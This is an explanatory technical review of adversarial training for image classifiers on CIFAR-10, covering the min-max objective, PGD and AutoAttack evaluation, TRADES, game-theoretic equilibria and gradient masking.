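# Adversarial training as a min-max problem: loss landscapes, over-parameterisation and the robust generalisation gap

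## Background: classifiers, attacks and how robustness is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories. Adversarial training trains a classifier to keep its answers when someone alters an input slightly to mislead it. At each training step, an attack changes the examples to increase the classifier's error, and the training procedure then adjusts the classifier to reduce its error on the changed examples. Researchers call this a min-max problem because the attack maximises the same quantity that training minimises. The method protects classifiers, but much more on the training images than on new ones. Theorists and experimenters have spent most of a decade studying why, and whether a larger network helps. Much of their work relies on a few ideas from machine learning and on one dataset of very small photographs.

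### Classifiers and how they learn

The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. Experimenters usually divide these by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

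A neural network passes those 3,072 numbers through layers of arithmetic to produce ten scores, or logits, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The adjustable numbers in these layers are the weights, written together as θ. Training needs a measure of error that changes smoothly with the weights, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. The softmax function converts the scores z into probabilities, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j), and the loss on an image x with correct label y is L(θ, x, y) = −log p_y. The loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gives a probability of 0.01. Accuracy only counts whether the top class is right, whereas the loss also reflects how confident a wrong answer is. Average loss on a test set can therefore rise while accuracy stays the same, a complication that recurs in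 work on overfitting.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains the classifier using the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. At each update, SGD draws a small random batch of training images, computes the gradient of their average loss, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces this loss, θ ← θ − η∇L, where the learning rate η sets the step size. *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018) uses typical settings, with batches of 128 images, a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and drops three times, and 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, or roughly 78,000 updates.

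The network in that recipe is a WideResNet, an architecture widely used in robustness research. Residual networks pass an image through a chain of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its own input. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) widened the blocks instead of lengthening the chain, and named its networks by depth and then width. WRN-28-10, or WideResNet-28-10, has 28 convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters over the image), and its blocks have ten times as many filters per layer as the original thin design. The number of parameters grows in proportion to depth but with the square of width, because widening the network multiplies both the inputs and the outputs of a layer. At depth 40, going from width 2 to width 4 raises the count from 2.2 million to 8.9 million. WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million parameters.

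### Fitting the data and generalising from it

WRN-28-10 thus has about 730 weights for every training image in CIFAR-10. A network is over-parameterised if it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit its training set. Such a network can usually interpolate the data, meaning it can reach zero training error, but it may still do worse on new images. The generalisation gap measures this difference as training accuracy minus test accuracy, or as test loss minus training loss.

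Textbook statistics predicts that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. The error falls while the model is too simple for the data, then rises once the model can fit the noise. In double descent, test error can fall a second time if the model keeps growing. The peak between the two descents is near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model first fits the training data exactly.

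Linear regression with n data points and p coefficients shows the mechanism, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as one of the cleanest solvable cases. When p = n, typically only one set of coefficients fits the sample, noise included. Those coefficients may have to be huge, so test error spikes. When p is far above n, infinitely many sets fit, and gradient descent started near zero settles on the one with the smallest norm, which is much less sensitive to the noise. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) traces the peak in test error to the smallest singular value of the data matrix. Fitting in effect divides by this value, which is close to zero when p is near n. Researchers call it benign overfitting when a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well.

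None of this means that a bigger model is always better. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that ordinary regularisation, including early stopping, tends to remove the double-descent shape, and that studies of how language models and vision transformers scale generally do not show it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduced both double descent and benign overfitting with simple linear models. One example, a 150th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, can fit pure noise but gives a simple curve on simple data. Wilson argues that generalisation depends on which of the many fitting solutions a method favours, and that the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to this. All these results concern unaltered inputs, and it is far from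 clear that they hold when an attacker can change the inputs.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported that such an attacker can succeed easily. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong class, and for every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, computed against a particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero, while random noise more than fifteen times as large left half the digits correctly classified.

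The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a network that labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the image instead of the weights, and moved every colour value by 0.007 in whichever direction raised the loss. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

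Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples as the combined effect of many tiny changes. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average absolute value m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε·m·n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so a shift of 8/255 changes the score by about 96m. If the weights are all the same size, shifts of 8/255 in random directions mostly cancel and typically change the score by less than 2m. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

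A fair test needs a limit on the change, and this limit is the perturbation budget ε. Two ways of measuring the change dominate:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With ε = 8/255, the standard budget for CIFAR-10, the attacker may move each of the 3,072 numbers by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, or about 3% of the range. A colour value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and all the values may move at once.
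- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5. Spread evenly, that allows only about 2.3 steps per value, but the attacker may also put all of it into one value and move that by half its range.

Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so robustness figures for the two budgets are not interchangeable. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use budgets small enough that no allowed change should alter the true label, and they concede that resistance to such changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in a wider sense. Rotations, colour shifts and stickers on objects fall outside these budgets.

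### Two loss landscapes

The loss L(θ, x, y) depends on both the weights and the image. With the weights fixed, the loss as a function of the image is the input loss landscape, which has 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10. The attacker climbs this landscape within the small region around the original image that the budget allows. With the data fixed, the loss as a function of the weights is the weight loss landscape, which has 36.5 million dimensions for WRN-28-10. SGD descends this landscape. In adversarial training, the height of the weight loss landscape at a given set of weights is the robust loss, the highest loss that an attack within the budget can cause for those weights. A step in the weights therefore changes the attack as well.

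Slope and curvature describe both landscapes. Take a loss with a single weight, L(w) = ½aw². Its slope at w is aw, and its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is a everywhere. The slope is zero at the minimum, w = 0, whatever a is, so telling a wide basin from a narrow one there requires the curvature. Moving the weight by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005 if a = 1 and by 0.5 if a = 100. Curvature also limits how fast one can train. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηa), so a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks w by a tenth when a = 1, but multiplies it by −9 when a = 100, and the iteration diverges.

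The curvature of a function of many variables depends on the direction. The Hessian is the table of all its second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th slope changes as the j-th variable changes. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the function bends upward most sharply. The Hessian for the weights of WRN-28-10 would have over a thousand trillion entries, so researchers estimate a few numbers that summarise it.

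A flat region in one landscape is easy to confuse with a flat region in the other, but the two may or may not occur together. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) measured the slope and curvature of the input landscape around the training images for networks of increasing size. Both peaked near the interpolation threshold, where test error also peaks, and then fell quickly as the networks grew. This finding is a correlation, and smoothness very close to an image is a weaker property than robustness to the worst change within 8/255.

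### What an attack can and cannot establish

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed change. There are too many possible changes to test them all. Even if changes are limited to whole steps of 1/255, each value in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 possible settings at ε = 8/255, so the number of candidate images can have nearly 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no efficient general method is known.

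In practice, researchers estimate robustness by attacking the network. If an attack finds a change to an image that fools the network, that image is not safe, but if it finds none, a better attack might still succeed. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack overestimates it.

Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. One common technique computes a range for each of the network's scores that is sure to contain that score for every allowed image. If the bottom of the correct class's range is above the top of every other class's range, no attack within the budget can succeed. The ranges are often too wide, so many safe images fail this check. The public RobustBench leaderboard includes one small network for which the lower bound nearly meets the upper bound from attacks. For that network, 32.24% of test images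 are certified and 32.64% are still classified correctly under attack, a difference of 40 images, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For most networks, the certified share is well below the share still correct under attack, especially when certification was not part of training.

The standard attack is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) designed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* after seeing many defences fail under closer testing. Most papers had relied on projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps up the loss and returns to the allowed set after each one. PGD's fixed step size is easy to choose badly, and its usual objective, cross-entropy, is sensitive to the scale of a network's scores. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant doesn't change the network's decisions,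 but it moves the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, applied to the cross-entropy loss;
- the same procedure applied to a ratio of score differences, which rescaling the scores cannot affect;
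- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network's output.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten percentage points lower. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

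RobustBench ranks published defences by this kind of test. Its maintainers rerun AutoAttack themselves, list any lower figure that another attack has achieved, and mark entries that used extra training data. They exclude networks whose gradients are generally zero, whose outputs are random, or which run an optimisation for every input, because such designs tend to obstruct attacks without making the network more robust. The lower figures matter because AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. For one listed model, the designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered it to 7.40%. Croce and colleagues responded by adding an automatic warning for any model on which Square Attack does noticeably better than the gradient-based attacks, which suggests that the gradients are misleading.

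An ordinarily trained WRN-28-10 on the leaderboard classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and 0.0% under attack. Robust networks usually have lower clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the CIFAR-10 models listed at 8/255 with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture and found a mean drop of 7.6 percentage points, or 7.9 for the 41 models with an exact match. The leaderboard does not report this drop. It also omits robust accuracy on the training images, so the robust generalisation gap has to come from studies that measured robust accuracy on both training and test images.

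## The min-max objective and what kind of game it is

Most work on adversarial training starts from an objective that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as

min_θ ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here δ is the change to the image and S is the set of allowed changes. For the standard CIFAR-10 budget, S contains every δ whose entries all lie between −8/255 and 8/255. E is the average over the population of labelled images the classifier might be given. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging allowed change to each image while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimisation searches for weights that make the resulting average loss, called the robust loss, small.

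Nobody can average over a population, so training uses the n examples at hand:

min_θ (1/n) Σ_i max_(δ_i∈S) L(θ, x_i + δ_i, y_i).

Every image has its own δ_i, and the worst change to one image does not depend on the changes to the others. A batch of 128 images therefore gives 128 separate attack problems.

Mądry and colleagues trace this kind of objective to the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed in the 1940s to judge a decision procedure by its largest expected loss. Robust optimisation later turned the idea into a general method, in which one specifies the set of values that the uncertain data may take and chooses the decision with the best worst-case result over that set. The 2017 paper applied this method to neural networks and showed that earlier attacks and defences fit the same formula. The gradient-sign method that altered the panda is a single step of the inner maximisation,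 and PGD repeats such steps. Danskin's theorem is the usual justification for then updating the weights on the altered images.

When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most ½, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.693. The share of images that any allowed attack can make it misclassify is therefore at most ρ(θ)/0.693. A robust loss of 0.07 would limit that share to about 10%, even for attacks not yet invented. If the loss is above 0.693, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information. The bound also requires the true maximum loss for each image, averaged over the whole population, whereas training has only the changes that PGD finds for images in the training set.

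### A linear classifier worked in full

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximisation has an exact solution that takes only a few lines of algebra to derive. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of wᵀx. The margin y·wᵀx is positive when the prediction is correct, and the logistic loss (the two-class cross-entropy) is log(1 + e^(−margin)).

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst change follows the weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues: the attacker moves every input by the full ε against the correct answer, δ_j = −ε·y·sign(w_j). This lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is ε‖w‖₁. The loss rises as the margin falls, so the worst case is

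max_δ L = log(1 + exp(−(y·wᵀx − ε‖w‖₁))).

Take w = (2, −1), x = (0.5, 0.2), y = +1 and ε = 0.1. The margin is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the loss is 0.371. The worst change is δ = (−0.1, +0.1), which moves the input to (0.4, 0.3). Since ‖w‖₁ = 3, the margin falls by 0.3 to 0.5, and the loss rises to 0.474. The input is still classified correctly. To flip the classification, the attacker would need ε above 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

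This formula no longer contains the attacker's maximisation, so training is an ordinary convex minimisation over w. The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles the penalty on large weights that statisticians often add to a loss, but here it is inside the loss, so scaling up w lowers the worst-case loss only on examples that the attacker cannot flip. Doubling w in the example doubles the worst-case margin to 1.0 and lowers the worst-case loss to 0.313. With ε = 0.3, the worst-case margin would be −0.1, and doubling w would raise the loss.

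With an ℓ2 budget, ‖w‖₂ replaces ‖w‖₁. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (Salehi and Hassibi, 2020) studies gradient descent on this version and allows each training example its own budget ε_i. If the budgets are small enough for some classifier to withstand all the attacks, the weights grow without limit while their direction approaches that of the shortest w satisfying y_i·wᵀx_i ≥ 1 + ε_i‖w‖₂ for every example, so examples with larger budgets end up farther from the boundary. When all the budgets are equal, ordinary training approaches the same direction. The attacks then make no difference in the limit, although convergence is so slow that Salehi and Hassibi ran their demonstration for 10¹³ iterations.

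### Who moves first

Mądry and colleagues call their objective a saddle point problem. A saddle point is a pair of choices, one for each player, from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. In game theory, this is a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The min-max objective, which does not need an equilibrium, describes a game in which the defender commits to weights first and the attacker then responds. In the reverse game, max-min, the attacker commits to a change for every input and the defender then picks the weights. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the max-min value is either equal to or lower than the min-max value.

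Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give an example on the number line. Half of the data sit at 0 and have a negative label. The other half have a positive label, with equal shares at −1 and at 1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers: A answers "positive" only to the left of −½, and B only to the right of ½. The attacker moves all the positive points to 0, where both classifiers answer "negative", so the defender loses that half of the data either way. The points that start at 0 are different, because a move to the left fools only A and a move to the right fools only B. The share of the data that each classifier gets wrong is then:

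| | Points at 0 move left | Points at 0 move right |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1 | ½ |
| Classifier B | ½ | 1 |

If the defender commits first, the attacker picks the matching direction and the error is 1. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the other classifier and the error is ½. The two values differ, so this game has no saddle point.

Randomising closes the gap. If the defender tosses a coin between A and B for each input, and the attacker knows the odds but not the result, either direction works half the time and the error is ¾. An attacker who also tosses a coin between left and right can guarantee an error of ¾ against either classifier. Neither side can improve by changing its strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is a mixed Nash equilibrium.

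The example depends on the defender having few classifiers. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of ½ whatever the attacker does, which beats the coin toss. If the defender may use it, the game has a saddle point without randomising. The attacker moves all the points to 0, where every classifier is wrong on half of them.

Meunier and colleagues prove that the min-max and max-min values are equal when both sides may randomise, given a bounded loss and a mild continuity condition. The defender can then get arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, though an exact one may not exist. The attacker needs randomness only when it moves first, because any known classifier, or known mixture of classifiers, has a single worst change for each input. The defender doesn't need randomness if the loss is convex in the weights and the set of allowed weights is convex. These conditions hold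 for logistic regression with bounded weights but not for deep networks.

The earlier paper *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker that incurs a small penalty for each point it moves, or for the distance it moves them, and so leaves alone every point it cannot flip. Near the boundary, it moves one class's points to the other side, and the few points of the opposite class that remain in the vacated strip become the majority there. The defender's best reply is to change its prediction in that strip, but then the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues prove that without randomness the game has no equilibrium, and that some mixture of classifiers beats any single one. Without the penalty, a trivial equilibrium can exist, in which the attacker moves every point towards the boundary and the defender has no useful reply.

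The practical gain from mixing is uncertain. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy for a mixture under a PGD attack adapted to it, against 42% for ordinary adversarial training. Meunier and colleagues ran an adapted attack with 100 steps and five restarts on mixtures of small residual networks and found a gain of little more than one percentage point. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Both results are upper bounds on robustness, and the smaller gain seems the safer estimate. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) reduces the computation by fixing a short list of known attacks and defences. This turns the game into a finite table that linear programming can solve, but the solution is an equilibrium only among the listed options.

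For a single network, the lack of a saddle point does little harm to the objective, because an attacker who can study the finished network moves second and min-max gives the right value for that case. It does cause problems for the theory of training. In *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019) update the weights and the changes to the images together instead of solving the inner problem afresh each time. They prove that this reaches a saddle point if the loss is convex in the weights and strictly concave in the changes, but state that deep networks satisfy neither condition.

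### Whether both players should use the same loss

The objective also assumes that attacker and defender care about the same quantity, cross-entropy. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, think this is a mistake. Their argument has five steps:

1. The real goal is a low classification error under attack, where each example counts 1 if the attacker can make the answer wrong and 0 otherwise. That game is zero-sum.
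2. The error jumps at the decision boundary and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient gives neither player a direction. Practitioners use cross-entropy instead.
3. This is safe for the defender. Cross-entropy, divided by log 2, is never below the error, and lowering an upper bound limits whatever lies under it.
4. It is unsafe for the attacker. The change with the highest cross-entropy may leave the answer correct while another allowed change would have flipped it.
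5. The attacker therefore needs an objective that tracks the error exactly, while the defender keeps cross-entropy. With two different objectives, the game is no longer zero-sum.

They support the fourth step with a small linear classifier that takes two inputs and gives three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At x = (0, −1) the scores are (1, 0, 0), and the first class is correct. The ℓ2 budget is 0.8. The change that maximises cross-entropy is (0, 0.8), which gives scores of (0.2, 0, 0) and a loss of about 0.97, but the classifier still predicts the first class. The change (0.57, 0.57) gives scores of about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the classifier predicts the third class, yet the loss is only about 0.92. Cross-entropy is highest here when both wrong classes gain on the correct one, but a misclassification needs only one of them to overtake it.

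This cannot happen with two classes, because the loss then depends only on the margin, as in the linear case above, so the change that raises the loss most also lowers the margin most. The discrepancy can be large when there are many classes. With ten classes, a prediction that gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and each of the others slightly less is right but has a loss of 2.21, while one that gives the correct class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51 is wrong but has a loss of only 0.71.

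In Robey and colleagues' formulation, the attacker maximises the score difference max over j ≠ y of f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ), where f_j is the score of class j and y is the true class. If the maximum over allowed δ is positive, the maximising δ gives an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists. Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), runs gradient ascent once for each wrong class and keeps the best result, so on CIFAR-10 it needs nine searches per image where PGD needs one. The defender then minimises cross-entropy on the image that BETA returns.

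BETA works well as an attack. On nine leading RobustBench models, 30 steps of BETA gave robust accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's in about a fifth of the time. This supports using score differences in attacks, but AutoAttack already did so. Its targeted attack, which optimises a ratio of score differences, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine models.

The results for training are more mixed. Robust test accuracy often falls late in adversarial training, so Robey and colleagues compared the best and last checkpoints of each small residual network (ResNet-18) they trained. Under a 10-step PGD attack, accuracy fell from 46.74% to 39.90% for the PGD-trained network, but only from 45.67% to 45.39% for the network trained with 10-step BETA. Under APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, it fell from 44.36% to 42.62% for the PGD-trained network and from 44.32%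 to 44.12% for the BETA-trained network. BETA therefore removed most of the late decline, but the size of that decline depends heavily on the attack, and the best checkpoints were about equally robust.

Before a conference accepted the paper, a reviewer pointed out that nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so the equivalence between score differences and error need not hold for the changes that BETA actually finds. Robey and colleagues quote this objection in *A message to the AC*, a draft of their replies. They agreed with it, but answered that no method for adversarial training has such a guarantee and that they aimed to find the correct problem to solve. Reviewers also called the phrase "fundamentally flawed" exaggerated and asked for results beyond one dataset and one small architecture. They replied that well-known earlier papers had relied on similar experiments.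 But Mądry and colleagues, one of the examples cited, had used handwritten digits as well as CIFAR-10, and citing earlier papers does not show that the effect carries over to larger networks. Robey repeated the argument in a doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

The first four steps of the argument hold, but Robey and colleagues go too far in saying that using cross-entropy "voids all guarantees" on robustness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, had already noted that the objective of Mądry and colleagues is an upper bound on robust error, though perhaps a loose one. If the cross-entropy stays below log 2 under every allowed change, no allowed change flips the answer, whichever one is worst. The alternative also minimises an upper bound on robust error, and a tighter one: 0.92 instead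 of 0.97 in the three-class example. Neither bound is guaranteed to hold if the attack misses the true maximum. The objection is therefore strongest against using cross-entropy attacks to test robustness, while for training it shows that the defender is minimising a looser bound than necessary.

### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

Zhang and colleagues tightened the bound in a different way. They split robust error into clean error and boundary error, the share of examples that the network classifies correctly but an attacker can push across the decision boundary. Lowering one can raise the other. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but an attacker can flip all its answers. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no boundary error, but it is wrong half the time.

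Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term. In the form that is now usual, the loss is

min_θ E [ L(θ, x, y) + β·max_(δ∈S) KL( p_θ(x) ‖ p_θ(x + δ) ) ],

where p_θ(x) is the list of class probabilities for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists agree and grows as they diverge. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any change of answer within the budget, whether or not the original answer was right, so it needs no labels. The number β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance. The search for δ cannot start at the image itself, where the divergence is zero and has no slope, so TRADES adds a little random noise first.

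TRADES is still a zero-sum game. The attacker cannot affect the first term of the loss, so maximising the divergence is the same as maximising the whole loss. The attacker now aims to make the model's answer differ from its answer on the clean input, rather than to make it wrong.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, raising β in TRADES from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a WideResNet-34-10 and β = 6, Zhang and colleagues reached 56.6% under attack and 84.9% on clean images, compared with 47.0% and 87.3% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. But when Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with both methods and attacked the best checkpoints with APGD, TRADES did slightly worse, with 43.3% accuracy compared with 44.4% for ordinary PGD training.

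## The inner maximisation: the loss around an input

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst allowed change to an input. Nobody has such a formula for a deep network, so training has to search for a damaging change by following the gradient. How well this search works depends on the shape of the input loss landscape within the budget, and training alters that shape.

### From one step to many

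Write g for the gradient of the loss at the image x. Close to x, the loss is approximately linear:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σ_j g_j δ_j.

If this approximation were exact, the worst change under an ℓ∞ budget would be δ_j = ε·sign(g_j), as for a linear classifier. This is the change used by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack that made the classifier label the panda a gibbon. Under the approximation, it raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁. Li and Yu (2022) derive this increase in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, then ask when the approximation fails.

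FGSM fails when the loss landscape curves. If the attacker moves every value by t in the direction of its gradient's sign, the loss changes, to second order, by at + ½bt², where a = ‖g‖₁ is the initial slope and b is the curvature in that direction. If b is negative, the loss peaks at t = a/|b| and returns to its starting value at t = 2a/|b|. With a peak at 3/255, an FGSM step of 8/255 goes past 6/255 and produces an image with a lower loss than the original, even though a step of 3/255 would have raised the loss.

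PGD reduces this risk by recomputing the gradient after each small step:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every colour value.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every value by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project back onto the allowed set. Any value more than ε from its original returns to the nearest permitted value, and any value outside the colour range returns to the end of the range.
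4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. A colour value of 120 can therefore rise to at most 128. If it starts at 125 and keeps rising, it goes to 127 and then to 129, which the projection lowers to 128. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a training update takes eight pairs of passes, seven for the attack and one to update the weights, compared with two pairs for FGSM. They used one random start per image, since each image gets a new start in the next epoch.

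### What 100,000 restarts found

PGD stops at a local maximum, and a different starting point might have led to a higher one. To find out how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images from CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits. They continued each run until the loss stopped rising, and tested both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks.

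The runs ended at many distinct maxima. Pairs were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed set (a straight-line distance of about 1.4 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255), and the angles between the changes to the input were close to 90°. The loss dipped between two maxima but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Yet for any one image the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, and they were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

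Mądry and colleagues concluded that a network trained to resist PGD should resist all first-order attacks, which use only the loss and its gradient. Their argument assumes that PGD gets close to the highest loss that gradients can reach. The restarts support this for the images tested, because they would have found a much higher maximum with a wide basin. Mądry and colleagues concede that a high but isolated maximum could still exist.

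The argument also depends on other gradient-based attacks reaching similar loss values. This is a conjecture, since every restart used the same step rule and the same cross-entropy objective. Similar losses also don't guarantee similar misclassification rates, because an attacker needs only one start that causes an error, and a small difference in loss can decide whether one does. On the paper's digit network, 20 restarts lowered accuracy under 40-step PGD from 93.2% to 90.4%.

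Moving from attack to defence requires the further assumption that training lowers the maxima instead of making them harder to find. The practical value of the conclusion also depends on attackers being limited to gradients. Mądry and colleagues compare this limit to cryptography, which protects against adversaries with limited computing power, and point out that first-order methods dominate optimisation in machine learning.

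### How well PGD stands in for stronger attacks

The CIFAR-10 network in their paper kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and RobustBench lists 44.04% under AutoAttack for its entry from that paper. The two figures probably come from different sets of weights, since clean accuracy is 87.3% in the paper and 87.14% on the leaderboard, so the small difference between them supports the conjecture less than it seems to.

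A cleaner test is the network that the group released through a public contest, *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Its accuracy was 47.04% under 20-step PGD, 45.21% with ten restarts, and 44.71% under the strongest attack submitted. Better attacks therefore lowered the measured accuracy of one fixed network by 2.3 percentage points. AutoAttack brings the total drop to 3.0 points if the leaderboard used these weights, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

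The gap is larger for some other training methods. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained ResNet-18 networks with more than twenty methods under the same settings. Switching the attack from 50-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 2.0 points for ordinary PGD training, 3.7 points for PGD training with a running average of the weights, and 6.0 points for LIET, a one-step method that removes label information during training. LIET was more accurate than PGD training with weight averaging under 50-step PGD (55.97% against 54.17%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (49.99% against 50.49%).

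Gradient-free search explains little of this. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), the networks trained with Pan's own one-step method scored 54.6% under 50-step PGD and 50.5% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's two self-adjusting versions of PGD produced nearly all of the drop, and its other two attacks added at most 0.02 points. So first-order attacks can beat plain PGD by about four points, which contradicts the strict form of the conjecture, though it remains a fair approximation for networks whose gradients are informative.

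### Gradient masking

A network shows gradient masking when it defeats gradient-based attacks without being more robust. The loss may be nearly flat around the image and rise sharply farther away, as can happen when a network's scores are very large. It may also be jagged, so that the gradient at one point poorly predicts the loss a short distance away. In either case PGD stalls at a low loss, and thousands of restarts could produce a tight cluster of low values, so the restart experiment alone cannot distinguish a robust network from a masked one. A better sign of masking is that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, outperforms PGD.

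TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, can produce masking by chance. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), two runs on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, differed only in their random seed:

| Run | Clean | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
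| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The network with the higher PGD accuracy was about half as robust as the other. The loss surface of the unstable network was visibly jagged. Li and colleagues also measured how much more the loss would rise, according to the linear approximation, if the attack moved from its final point to the best allowed point. This number is near zero for an attack that has converged. In the unstable run it jumped within one epoch (one pass through the training data), while PGD accuracy hardly changed.

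During the jump, the gradient of the divergence term spiked but that of the clean loss did not. Training accuracy on attacked images sometimes exceeded accuracy on clean ones. Li and colleagues infer that the network had overfitted to the training attack, so that the output differences this attack could find shrank while larger ones remained elsewhere. Some runs later recovered without intervention. For the others, Li and colleagues suggest adding Gaussian noise to the inputs when the convergence measure passes a threshold.

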